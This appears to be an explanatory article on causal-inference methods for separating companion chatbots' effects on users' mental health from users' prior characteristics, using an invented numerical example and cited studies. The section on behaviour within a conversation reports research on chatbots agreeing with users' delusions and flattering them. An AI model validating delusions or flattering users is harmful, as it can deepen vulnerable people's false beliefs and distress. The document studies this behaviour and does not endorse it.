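# Full matching and G-computation for attributing harm to AI systems rather than to their users

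## Telling an AI system's effect from its users' characteristics

Full matching and G-computation are two statistical methods for estimating the effect of an exposure when people chose whether to be exposed. Medical researchers use them to compare treatments when they have no randomised trial. The same methods apply to AI systems. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot harms its users can seldom randomly assign people to use it, so they usually have to work with records of people who chose to use it and people who didn't.

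Users and non-users may have differed before any of them used a chatbot. People in distress may go looking for a chatbot to talk to. If they do, users will be more distressed than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect on them, and a plain comparison of the two groups will mix the chatbot's effect with differences that were already there.

There is decent evidence that distressed people use chatbots more. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and asked how often they discussed mental health concerns with generative AI tools or chatbots. About 35% did so on at least one day in a typical week. Respondents who screened positive for moderate to severe depressive or anxiety symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of doing so, after adjustment for age, income, education and several other characteristics. (The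 odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) Respondents who had suicidal thoughts in the past year had about the same odds as others of using AI for support, but 2.42 times the odds of using it heavily. That last estimate is based on only 99 heavy users and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.49 to 3.95.

The respondents came from a commercial panel, so the 35% is not a national estimate. A more serious limit for studying harm is that the survey measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time. An odds ratio of 1.71 could appear whether distress led people to use chatbots or chatbots made people distressed, and Ueda and colleagues state explicitly that their design cannot establish cause.

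The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and raises the possibility that vulnerable people both use AI more and are more susceptible to its effects. Heavier use by vulnerable people distorts the comparison between users and non-users, while their greater susceptibility makes the effect itself larger among users than in the general population.

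### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the question precise with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a stated condition. Each person here has two, Y¹ if she uses the chatbot and Y⁰ if she doesn't. Each equals 1 if she becomes seriously distressed and 0 if she doesn't, and the chatbot's effect on her is Y¹ − Y⁰. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter in the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, traces the notation to Neyman's 1923 work and credits a 1974 paper by Rubin with spreading it through the social sciences.

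We can never observe both outcomes for the same person. If a woman has used the chatbot for three months, we can observe her Y¹, but no amount of further data on her will reveal her Y⁰, the outcome she would have had over those months without it. Averages over groups are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y¹ − Y⁰ over a whole population, or the difference in average outcome if everyone used the system rather than no one. The effect on users, which the literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), is the same mean over only the people who use the system. The effect on non-users (ATU) is the mean over the people who don't.

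Giving each person just two potential outcomes assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people use the system. A teenager who has never installed a companion app may still be lonelier because her friends now spend their evenings on them, so her Y⁰ depends on what her friends do. In such a case, as Hernán and Robins (2020) point out in *Causal Inference*, "the effect on her" has no single meaning until we specify who else is exposed. The ATE is probably the quantity most at risk from interference, since it compares a world in which everybody uses the system with one in which nobody does, and friendships might be rather different in those two worlds.

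### An invented population

The running example and all its figures are invented. Researchers record how distressed 10,000 adults are before any of them has tried a companion chatbot, an app built for conversation and company. Some then start using one, and others don't. Three months later, the researchers record who has become seriously distressed.

| Distress at baseline | Adults | Users | Non-users | Risk without use | Risk with use |
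|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 800 | 7,200 | 5% | 6% |
| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 50% |

Baseline distress is a confounder in this population, meaning a characteristic that affects both whether someone uses the chatbot and how they fare. It raises the chance of use from 10% to 50%, and the risk of serious distress even without the chatbot from 5% to 40%.

A person's propensity score is the probability that they use the system, given their recorded characteristics. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, only two scores are possible, 0.10 for the low-distress group and 0.50 for the high-distress group. In real populations, several characteristics can predict use. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people currently in counselling had about twice the odds of using AI for support as people who had never had any, and people outside the labour force had about half the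 odds of those in it. With many characteristics, analysts often estimate the score by logistic regression, as Chatton, Le Borgne and colleagues (2020) describe in *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference*. This model turns a weighted sum of the characteristics into a probability.

Directly comparing users with non-users overstates the chatbot's effect. Among the 1,800 users, 48 people from the low-distress group and 500 from the high-distress group become seriously distressed, a total of 548, or 30.44%. Among the 8,200 non-users, the counts are 360 and 400, a total of 760, or 9.27%. The crude gap is therefore 21.2 percentage points, and users look more than three times as likely as non-users to become seriously distressed. Yet the table shows that the chatbot adds only 1 point of risk in the low-distress group and 10 points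 in the high-distress group.

### Dividing the crude gap

Because the example is invented, we can specify outcomes that no real study would ever observe. Without the chatbot, there would have been 40 cases among the 800 low-distress users and 400 among the 1,000 high-distress users, for an overall risk of 440 in 1,800, or 24.4%. If all 8,200 non-users had used the chatbot, 932 of them would have been cases, or 11.4%.

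| | Risk with use | Risk without use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 users | 30.4% (observed) | 24.4% (never observed) | 6.0 points (ATT) |
| 8,200 non-users | 11.4% (never observed) | 9.3% (observed) | 2.1 points (ATU) |
| All 10,000 | 14.8% | 12.0% | 2.8 points (ATE) |

Each effect is the difference between the two outcomes in one row of this table. The crude gap is the difference between two diagonal cells, users with the chatbot and non-users without it, so both the exposure and the people differ. A short proof separates these two sources of the gap. In it, E[Y | user] is the mean observed outcome among users, and the other terms are defined likewise.

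Crude gap = E[Y | user] − E[Y | non-user]

= E[Y¹ | user] − E[Y⁰ | non-user]

= (E[Y¹ | user] − E[Y⁰ | user]) + (E[Y⁰ | user] − E[Y⁰ | non-user])

= effect on users + baseline-risk difference

Replacing Y with Y¹ among users and with Y⁰ among non-users relies on consistency, the assumption that the exposure is defined well enough for each person's observed outcome to equal their potential outcome under it. If "uses a companion chatbot" covers both ten minutes a week and four hours a night, there is no single Y¹. The remaining step subtracts and adds back E[Y⁰ | user], the mean outcome users would have had without the chatbot, which is the cell missing from the table. This leaves the total difference unchanged but lets the observed mean of each group be compared with that missing value.

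In the example, the identity is 21.2 = 6.0 + 15.2. The baseline-risk difference, here 15.2 points, is the gap in outcomes between users and non-users that would remain if nobody used the system. It is usually called selection bias. *Selection Problem*, a section of an online guide to data analysis, uses that term and sets out the same two-part sum.

Harm can be divided between an AI system and the characteristics of its users in exactly this sense. Without the chatbot, the users' risk would fall by 6.0 points, from 30.4% to 24.4%. It would still be 15.2 points higher than the non-users' risk, because more of the users were highly distressed to begin with. An analyst who attributed the whole crude gap to the chatbot would blame it for about 381 of the 548 cases among users, when it accounts for 108.

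Those 108 cases are a total for the group, and we can't tell from the calculation which of the 548 people they are. The total is also net, so if the chatbot harmed some users and prevented harm to others, it harmed more than 108 people.

The identity holds whether the chatbot raises or lowers risk, and its two parts can easily have opposite signs. Suppose the chatbot had no effect on people with low distress and cut the risk for people with high distress from 40% to 35%. This is plausible, since Ueda and colleagues cite studies in which conversational agents reduced depressive symptoms. The users' risk would then be 21.7%, which is 2.8 points lower than it would have been without the chatbot, but a crude comparison would make the chatbot look harmful because their risk would still be 12.4 points higher than that of non-users.

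Causal Inference: The Mixtape gives an example of the same reversal. Ten imaginary cancer patients see a perfect doctor, who knows how long each would live after surgery and after chemotherapy and always picks the better option. Surgery gives the patients who get it an extra 4.4 years on average. On chemotherapy, though, those patients would have lived 4.8 years less on average than the patients who actually received it. The crude difference in average survival between the two groups is therefore 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4 years, so surgery appears to shorten life even though it lengthened the lives of the patients who had it.

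Many studies report ratios instead of differences, in which case the two parts multiply. Users in the running example have about 3.3 times the risk of non-users. This ratio is the product of 1.25 for the chatbot's effect on users (30.4% over 24.4%) and 2.64 for users' higher baseline risk (24.4% over 9.3%).

### Why the ATE, ATT and ATU differ

The same chatbot can have different average effects depending on whom the average covers. Suppose it adds 10 points of risk for a highly distressed person and 1 point for anyone else. Highly distressed people make up 56% of users, 20% of the whole population and 12% of non-users, so the average effect is 6.0 points for users, 2.8 for the whole population and 2.1 for non-users. If the chatbot added the same amount of risk in both groups, the three averages would be equal, however much more likely one group was to use it.

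The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by the shares of users and non-users: 0.18 × 6.0 + 0.82 × 2.1 = 2.8. *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* uses this to split the crude gap further, into the ATE, the baseline-risk difference, and the share of non-users times the difference between the ATT and ATU. In the example, that gives 21.2 = 2.8 + 15.2 + 3.2.

The extra 3.2 points could reasonably be attributed to either the users or the chatbot. They arise because the people most susceptible to the chatbot are also the most likely to start using it, so they reflect who the users are. But they would disappear without the chatbot, so the two-part identity includes them in the 6.0 points it assigns to the system. Which description is right depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and can't be determined statistically. Researchers have to choose the estimand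 before they choose a method.

### Recovering the missing figure

An analyst with real data would have only the diagonal of the second table. To get the effect on users, the analyst would need to fill in only one more cell, the 24.4%.

A randomised trial separates the chatbot's effect from its users' characteristics by assigning use at random. The two groups would then have the same mean Y⁰ apart from chance, so the baseline-risk difference would be about zero and the crude gap in this population would be close to the ATE of 2.8 points. Without randomisation, an analyst has to assume exchangeability, meaning that among people alike on the recorded characteristics, use is unrelated to potential outcomes. Under that assumption, the 1,000 highly distressed non-users, with their risk of 40%, can stand in for the 1,000 highly distressed users, and the low-distress non-users, with their risk of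 5%, can stand in for the low-distress users. Weighting the two risks by the proportions of high- and low-distress users gives 24.4%, the users' estimated risk without the chatbot.

It is a strong assumption that the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between users and non-users. Imagine two adults with the same high score on the distress questionnaire. One has just lost her husband and downloads a companion app because the house is quiet, while the other doesn't use the app. The widow's prospects over the next three months were probably worse than the other adult's, with or without the app. If nobody recorded the bereavement, the comparison will attribute some of the effect of her grief to the app.

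No test can show that exchangeability holds, because checking it would mean comparing users and non-users on, say, Y⁰, which is never observed for users. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with made-up data on heart transplants, in which 69% of the patients who received a new heart were in critical condition beforehand, compared with 43% of those who did not. Transplant patients die more often in the crude comparison, but among patients in the same condition, the risk of death is the same with or without a transplant (a risk ratio of exactly 1). Concluding that the transplant has no effect assumes that no other risk factor is unevenly distributed between the groups. If transplant patients also had more of some unrecorded risk factor, the same data would be compatible with a transplant that saves lives, and if they had less of it, with one that kills. Distinguishing these cases requires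 knowledge from outside the data about why people received the treatment they did.

The remaining assumption is positivity, which requires that every kind of person have some chance of using the system and some chance of not using it. A companion app that locked out everyone who reported suicidal thoughts at sign-up would violate it. Without any such users, an analyst could not learn how the app affects people like them, and so could not estimate the ATE or the effect on non-users, but might still be able to estimate the effect on the people the app admitted. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues, 2026) notes that positivity is the only one of the four assumptions that can be checked empirically. An analyst can do so by looking for kinds of people who appear only among users or only among non-users. In the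 running example, both groups contain plenty of each kind of person.

Given these assumptions, full matching fills in a user's missing outcome from the non-users in the same matched set, and a non-user's from the users. Each set holds one user and one or more similar non-users, or one non-user and several similar users. G-computation fits a model that predicts the outcome from chatbot use and the recorded characteristics, then uses it to predict every person's outcome with the chatbot and without it.

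## What counts as exposure to an AI system

An effect is a comparison between two courses of action, so a causal claim that names only one of them is incomplete. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking but prevent it compared with smoking two packs. "The AI caused it" also leaves out the alternative, and it is ambiguous because "the AI" could mean having the product at all, spending hours on it, receiving a certain kind of reply, or having one version rather than another.

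### What users would do instead

A distressed adult who doesn't open a companion chatbot late at night will do something else. In the running example, highly distressed adults have a 50% risk of serious distress with the chatbot and a 40% risk without it. The 40% is an average over whatever the non-users do instead. Suppose they divide equally among four activities, and that the differences in risk are due to the activities rather than to who chooses them.

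| Instead of the companion chatbot | Risk | Effect of the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a friend | 30% | +20 points |
| Using a search engine | 38% | +12 points |
| Nothing in particular | 42% | +8 points |
| Using another chatbot | 50% | 0 points |

These four effects average 10 points, but the average depends on how non-users are divided among the four activities. If half of them turned to another chatbot and the rest divided equally among the other three activities, the non-users' risk would be 43.3%. The companion chatbot's effect would then be 6.7 points, although the chatbot itself had not changed.

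Researchers running a randomised trial also have to choose an alternative to compare with the AI system. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health relative to the games. That result doesn't show how the companion compares with phoning a friend. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the report of the trial itself, mentions another study with a different comparison, in which the control group used AI and the internet as they normally would.

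In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, chosen at random. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services to keep participants from switching to a competitor. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, and in-person contact rose. In 7.7% of written responses, participants described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If the extension had blocked only ChatGPT, more participants would presumably have asked another assistant, and loneliness might have fallen less. In the one-day group 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the fourteen-day group, but an analysis that reweighted for dropout gave similar estimates.

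### Any use against none

The consistency assumption can hold even when "use" is loosely defined, provided every kind of use would lead to the same outcome. According to Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues, the assumption requires both a clear definition of each condition and data with enough information about the versions of the exposure that occurred.

How people came to be exposed can also matter. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers stop early and others continue for months, exclusively or with supplements. Babies whose mothers chose to start may therefore differ in weight at three months from babies whose mothers were assigned to start. Likewise, a person who sought out a companion app may use it differently from someone who found it preinstalled on their phone.

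Suppose half of the 1,000 highly distressed users in the running example are light users, for whom the chatbot adds 4 points of risk, and half are heavy users, for whom it adds 16. The average is 10 points, as before. If only a quarter were heavy users, it would be 7. VanderWeele and Hernán set out conditions under which analysts can still estimate an overall effect when an exposure has several versions. Comparing any use with none is therefore still meaningful, but the effect depends on the mix of users at the time, so a study from one year may be a poor guide to the next.

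Epidemiologists disagree about how strictly to apply consistency. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate it because they don't specify how anyone would change a person's weight. Exercise and liposuction can both lower body mass index but can affect survival differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that requiring a specified intervention would stop researchers from estimating how many deaths are attributable to obesity itself, and would have epidemiologists study interventions rather than the causes of disease. Judea Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, similarly treats interventions as convenient ways to probe causal relations that exist independently of them.

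The dispute matters less for a chatbot than for obesity, since a company built the chatbot and can withdraw or alter it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a harder case, because it might end through therapy, a new relationship or an abrupt change to the product, and these could have very different consequences. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes a Reddit post about long dependence on an AI system followed by distress after a platform change. Anyone estimating "the effect of dependence" would have to specify which way of ending it they mean.

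### Hours of use

Hours, like "use", combine very different activities, so an hour of drafting emails counts the same as an hour of romantic role-play. An extra hour also replaces some other activity, and an hour taken from sleep will probably do more damage than an hour taken from television. Researchers comparing three hours a day with one therefore need to state what fills the extra two hours and what they replace.

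Cut-offs make this worse, because a study that defines heavy use as more than an hour a day puts someone who uses the system for 61 minutes in the same condition as someone who uses it for six hours. VanderWeele and Hernán treat an exposure split at a cut-off as one with multiple versions.

Daily hours of use may also be an incomplete measure of exposure. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants' usual daily time on AI made no detectable difference to how much giving it up reduced their loneliness, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up. The researchers randomised abstention and took hours from participants' own reports, so this result doesn't estimate the effect of hours. It does suggest that two people with equal daily hours can have quite different exposures if one has used the system for a month and the other for three years.

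### A behaviour within a conversation

Some complaints are about a particular behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's delusion. The alternative is then a different reply to the same message. The chatbot might contradict the user, change the subject or urge him to see a doctor. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting delusions is often ineffective, so agreement could be harmful compared with a referral to a doctor but no worse than contradiction. A user who dislikes the alternative reply can also switch to another chatbot that agrees with him.

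The larger difficulty is that the user's own messages help to produce the behaviour. A chatbot can agree with a delusion only after somebody has expressed one. People who express more delusions give it more opportunities to agree, and they are probably more likely to deteriorate whatever it replies. Differences in baseline risk therefore confound a comparison between people who received agreement and people who didn't, even if they all used the chatbot.

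Mehta and colleagues tried to measure how much users and chatbots influence each other. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people with delusions, recruited partly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. Users' immediate influence on chatbots was much stronger than the reverse (log-odds coefficients of 5.68 and 1.25). It also faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns against 0.81, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was larger.

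A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This is some evidence against the view that the chatbots only echoed delusions that would have developed anyway. But Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one message can predict another without causing it. For example, a run of sleepless nights could make a user's messages more delusional for a week and also lead the chatbot to agree more during that time.

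Even random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because it randomises the chatbot's instructions but not the conversation that follows. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil one. The therapist calms it down and the troll trades insults with it, so the troll's conversation becomes much more uncivil, for reasons that may also affect the outcome.

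To isolate a single reply, an analyst would have to hold the conversation so far fixed and vary only what comes next. Fresh and Shin show what this requires:

- Given the conversation so far, nothing unrecorded may affect both the next reply and the outcome. A user's mood or growing conviction could easily do so.
- The same words must amount to the same exposure. "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissals.
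- Each kind of reply must sometimes occur after that kind of conversation. If a chatbot always agrees after a hundred messages of mutual encouragement, the logs contain no disagreement to compare.

A reply can also have several features at once. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and that chatbots often rephrased and extended a user's idea while telling him how important it was. If such a user gets worse, it is hard to know whether the agreement or the flattery was responsible.

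Simulation avoids some of this. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took simulated conversations at the first seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a milder one and continued both versions. The two versions initially differed only in that reply, and a gap between them remained detectable over the next five turns. However, the study scored conversations and did not measure distress in real people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly on the evidence. In that model, a chatbot's bias towards validating the user's claims helps make the user confident of falsehoods. This result establishes a possible mechanism but does not show how much harm it does to actual people.

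### One version against another

Comparing versions of a chatbot removes the need to isolate a single reply. Fresh and Shin define a policy as the rule a chatbot uses to turn a conversation into its next message, and the policy effect as the difference in average outcomes between two policies. Users still shape their conversations, but their contributions are now part of what happens under each version. If a company gives a new version to a random half of its users, the two halves will be alike except for chance differences.

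Suppose the company behind the chatbot in the running example adds a safeguard that cuts the chatbot's effect on highly distressed users from 10 points to 4 and changes nothing for other users.

| | Cases, high distress (1,000 users) | Cases, low distress (800 users) | All cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 500 | 48 | 548 | 30.4% |
| With safeguard | 440 | 48 | 488 | 27.1% |
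| Product removed | 400 | 40 | 440 | 24.4% |

The safeguard prevents 60 cases among the 1,800 users, or 3.3 points, while removing the product prevents 108, or 6.0 points. The difference of 48 cases, or 2.7 points, is harm that both versions cause. A product can improve with every release and still leave users worse off than having no product, and a study that compared only the versions could not detect this remaining harm.

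The figure for removal assumes that users would then do whatever non-users do. If half the users in each group instead moved to a rival app with the same effects as the current version, removal would avert only 54 cases, fewer than the 60 averted by the safeguard. The safeguard would avert only 48 cases if 200 highly distressed users found it irritating and moved to that rival.

Versions also have to stay fixed long enough to study. A product name can cover many updates, so "version" should probably mean a dated release with its settings. The policy effect can also be hard to interpret. If a safeguard meant to reduce agreement with delusions also shortened conversations, the comparison would give only the combined effect of both changes.

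Without random assignment, people who use one version of a chatbot may differ from people who use another. For instance, those who joined after an update may be less committed than early adopters. Full matching and G-computation apply here as they do when comparing use with non-use, with the old version replacing "no chatbot". The two groups may well be easier to compare than users and non-users, since everyone in both chose to use a chatbot.

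### Writing down the trial

Once researchers have chosen an exposure and an alternative, they still have to decide when exposure begins. One way to decide is target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would have run and then copy its start date, eligibility rules and follow-up as closely as their records allow. They don't have to be able to run the trial. For example, *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* applies the approach to religious attendance, which no researcher could ethically assign.

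For the running example, the trial would enrol adults who have not used a companion chatbot in the past year and are not yet seriously distressed. It would assign them to start using one or not, and count cases of serious distress over three months. Time zero is the moment when a person meets the eligibility rules, enters one of the two groups and begins follow-up. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) shows that bias can arise when these three events happen at different times, even if researchers have recorded every confounder.

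Time zero for someone who starts using the app is the day she starts, but a person who never uses it has no such day and may be eligible in every month of the study. Hernán and colleagues suggest either picking one of those months at random or treating each as a new trial and entering the person in all of them, with a statistical correction for counting her repeatedly.

Comparing hours of use takes more work, because on the first morning a person's record fits both plans, "under an hour a day for three months" and "over an hour a day for three months". One solution is to copy each person's record, assign one copy to each plan and stop following a copy once the person's behaviour departs from its plan. People who depart from a plan may differ from those who keep to it, so the analyst also has to adjust for those differences.

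Mistakes about time zero are common. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias of this kind.

**Studying only long-standing users** can hide harm if users who become distressed quit. Of the 1,000 highly distressed adults who started using the chatbot, 500 became seriously distressed. Suppose 200 of those 500 then deleted the app, and researchers surveyed only the remaining 800 users. They would find 300 cases, or 37.5%, against 40% among non-users, so the chatbot would seem to reduce risk when it actually adds 10 percentage points. If they also counted the 200 who quit as non-users, the non-users' risk would become 600 in 1,200, or 50%, and the chatbot would look strongly protective.

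Hansford and colleagues describe a similar case with hormone therapy. An observational study compared women already taking it with women who weren't, and found less coronary heart disease among those taking it. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women given the therapy. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started therapy with women who didn't, they found a similar increase.

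Using later information to decide who was a user can bias the comparison. Suppose an analyst defines users as people who opened the app in each of the three months after downloading it. Someone who goes into hospital in the second week and never opens the app again can't qualify, so her case is either dropped or counted among the non-users. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which this kind of error produced a hazard ratio (the ratio of the rates at which the outcome occurs in the two groups) of 0.56, an apparently large benefit. With the start dates aligned, the ratio was 1.12, and its confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect.

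**Recording characteristics after use began.** If researchers first measure distress a month after people download the app, the app may already have raised some users' distress from low to high. The analysis will then compare these users with non-users who were highly distressed all along, and will attribute some of the harm the app did to the users' characteristics.

**Adjusting for the results of use.** Loneliness measured before someone starts using a chatbot may be a confounder, in which case the analyst should adjust for it. Loneliness measured two months later may be a result of using the chatbot. Suppose chatbot use adds 10 points of risk, 6 of them because it makes people lonelier. Comparing users with non-users who are equally lonely at two months would remove roughly those 6 points from the estimate.

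The error can be even larger because, among equally lonely people, the non-users must have become lonely for some other reason, perhaps a bereavement. That reason may also raise their risk of distress, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* (Bucher and Chammartin, 2025) gives the general rule that the characteristics adjusted for must not be consequences of the exposure.

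**Reverse causation.** A man becomes acutely distressed on Monday, downloads a companion app on Tuesday, and reports both in a survey on Friday. The survey doesn't show which came first. If time zero is Tuesday, Monday's distress is either a baseline characteristic or a reason to exclude him, and only what happens afterwards can count as an outcome. How well this works depends on the records. Even with a well-chosen start date, distress that was already building on Tuesday but was too mild for a questionnaire to detect remains an unrecorded confounder.

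Long-standing users are the right people for studying the effect of stopping. For this question, Hernán and colleagues recommend a different target trial, one that assigns current users to stop or continue. Zhao and colleagues in effect ran such a trial, with a control group that stopped for one day. The effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. For example, someone who drifted away from his friends over two years of heavy use may not regain those friendships after two weeks without the system.

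### Effects on people who don't use the system

All these comparisons also assume no interference, meaning that one person's use of the system does not affect another person's outcome. If a father's evenings with a companion chatbot make his daughter lonelier, and she is in the study as a non-user, her distress raises the risk in the comparison group and makes the chatbot look less harmful to users than it is.

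Suppose the 5% risk among the 7,200 low-distress non-users in the running example would be 4% if nobody around them used the chatbot. The extra percentage point amounts to 72 cases, none of which are among the 108 that the earlier calculation attributed to the product. The low-distress users' risk would also be 4% rather than 5% if nobody used the chatbot, which adds another 8 cases. Removing the product would then avert 188 cases, but even a perfect comparison of similar users and non-users would find only 108.

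In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some participants who gave up AI took their questions to relatives and colleagues instead, which is one way such effects can arise. Those relatives and colleagues may have enjoyed the company or resented the interruptions, but the researchers surveyed only the participants, so we don't know which. One remedy is to compare whole households in which someone uses a chatbot with similar households in which nobody does, and to count everyone's outcomes. This captures effects within a family but misses those on friends and colleagues.

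The system can also connect its users. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that learns which arguments work on sceptical people and then uses them in later conversations with others. Each person's experience then depends on who used the system before her, and grouping users by household in the analysis would not remove that dependence.

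## Which effect a regulator would want to know

A regulator needs to know the average effect over the people whose exposure a decision would change, and those people differ from one decision to another. In the running example, withdrawing the companion chatbot would change nothing for the 8,200 adults who don't use it, so that decision depends on the average effect on the 1,800 who do.

| Decision | People whose exposure changes | Estimand | Running example |
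|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot | Users | Effect on users (ATT) | 6.0 points, 108 cases |
| Give it to everyone, starting from no users | Whole population | ATE | 2.8 points, 280 cases |
| Extend it to everyone who doesn't yet use it | Non-users | Effect on non-users (ATU) | 2.1 points, 172 cases |
| Require the safeguard | Users | Difference between versions among users | 3.3 points, 60 cases |
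| Set a minimum age | Users below that age | Effect on users of that age | No figure (ages not recorded) |
| Add a warning or age check | Users who stop because of it | Effect on those users | Depends on who stops |

A school authority that wants to give every pupil a chatbot needs the ATE if no pupil has one yet. If some pupils already have one, the authority needs the ATU, because the rollout would not change anything for them. Either estimate could be misleading if it is based on data from people who sought out a chatbot, since pupils who get one from their school may use it differently.

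A regulator considering a minimum age of 16 would want to know the effect on users under 16. The average effect over all users would understate it if younger users are more susceptible, as highly distressed users are in the running example (an effect of 10 points, compared with 1 point for other users).

Some children will get past the age check used to enforce a minimum age. An age check or a warning helps only the people who stop using the chatbot because of it. Suppose 220 users stop using it because of a warning, 200 with low distress and 20 with high distress. If the chatbot affects them as it affects others with the same level of distress, the warning prevents 4 cases. If all 220 were highly distressed, it would prevent 22.

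Statisticians call the people whose behaviour an intervention changes compliers. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, doubt that the average effect on compliers is very useful in practice, because the data don't fully reveal who the compliers are and the group may change from one occasion to the next. A regulator can avoid this problem by having the company show the warning to a random half of users and comparing the number of cases in each half. This measures the effect of issuing the warning, which is what the regulator has to decide on. The effect may be very small, though. Four cases among 1,800 users is about 0.2 percentage points, far too small a difference for a trial of that size to detect.

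### The effect on users or the ATE

For harm already done, the effect on users is the natural default. The chatbot accounts for 108 of the 548 cases that occurred among users. The ATE corresponds to 280 cases, but 172 of them would occur only if every non-user took up the chatbot.

The available data can also be a reason to estimate the effect on users (the ATT). *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) notes that the choice between the ATT and the ATE will probably depend on data availability as well as on substantive reasons. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) points out that analysts may be able to estimate the ATT but not the ATE when the two groups have little overlap in their characteristics.

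Drug regulation offers some support too. Companies sometimes test a drug in a trial with no control group and take their comparison patients from elsewhere. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) says the ATT is typically the primary estimand for regulatory approval in this setting, and calls the ATE somewhat ambiguous because its population is just the two groups pooled. A chatbot study can have the same problem. If researchers recruited 1,800 users and 1,800 non-users from the running example, the ATE in their sample would be about 4 points. That is the effect in a population where half of adults use the chatbot, which exists only in the study. To recover the true 2.8 points, they would have to weight the sample to match the real population.

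The ATE is more useful for comparing products. Suppose a second app has the same effects as the first, 1 point for less distressed users and 10 points for highly distressed ones, but only 10% of its users are highly distressed, against 56% for the first. The average effect on users is 1.9 points for the second app and 6.0 for the first. These figures differ only because the apps have different users, so they would mislead a regulator who used them to rank the apps. The ATE, averaged over the same population of 10,000 adults, is 2.8 points for both apps.

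The effect on users can also change when the product doesn't. Suppose phone makers start preinstalling the first app, and another 4,000 low-distress adults begin using it. It now causes 148 cases among 5,800 users instead of 108 among 1,800. The effect on users has fallen from 6.0 points to 2.6, so the app looks safer even though it harms 40 more people. The ATE stays at 2.8 points, but applying it to the 5,800 users would predict 162 cases instead of 148. The regulator could make a better forecast by averaging the effects in each distress group over the user population it expects, as long as new users respond like existing users with the same level of distress.

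Both averages can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose the chatbot lowered the risk for low-distress adults from 5% to 3% and raised it for highly distressed adults from 40% to 48%. If everyone used the chatbot, it would prevent 160 cases in the first group and cause 160 in the second, so the ATE would be zero. The effect on users would be an increase of 3.6 points, because highly distressed adults are more common among users. But that effect would also be zero if the users were 4,000 low-distress adults and 1,000 highly distressed adults.

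Average symptom scores have a similar weakness. If 99% of users improved by 1 point on a questionnaire and 1% got worse by 20 points, the average improvement would be about 0.8 points. A regulator concerned about severe deterioration therefore has to define it as a separate outcome and estimate its risk. Estimating effects by subgroup helps only if researchers recorded the characteristic that makes people susceptible.

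### Differences, ratios and counts

Once a regulator has chosen whose outcomes to average, it still has to choose how to express the result. A regulator deciding whom to protect first would learn much more from risk differences than from risk ratios. In the running example, the ratios are similar, at 1.2 in the low-distress group and 1.25 in the high-distress group. But the chatbot raises risk by 1 percentage point in the low-distress group, or one extra case for every 100 users, and by 10 percentage points in the high-distress group, or one extra case for every 10 users.

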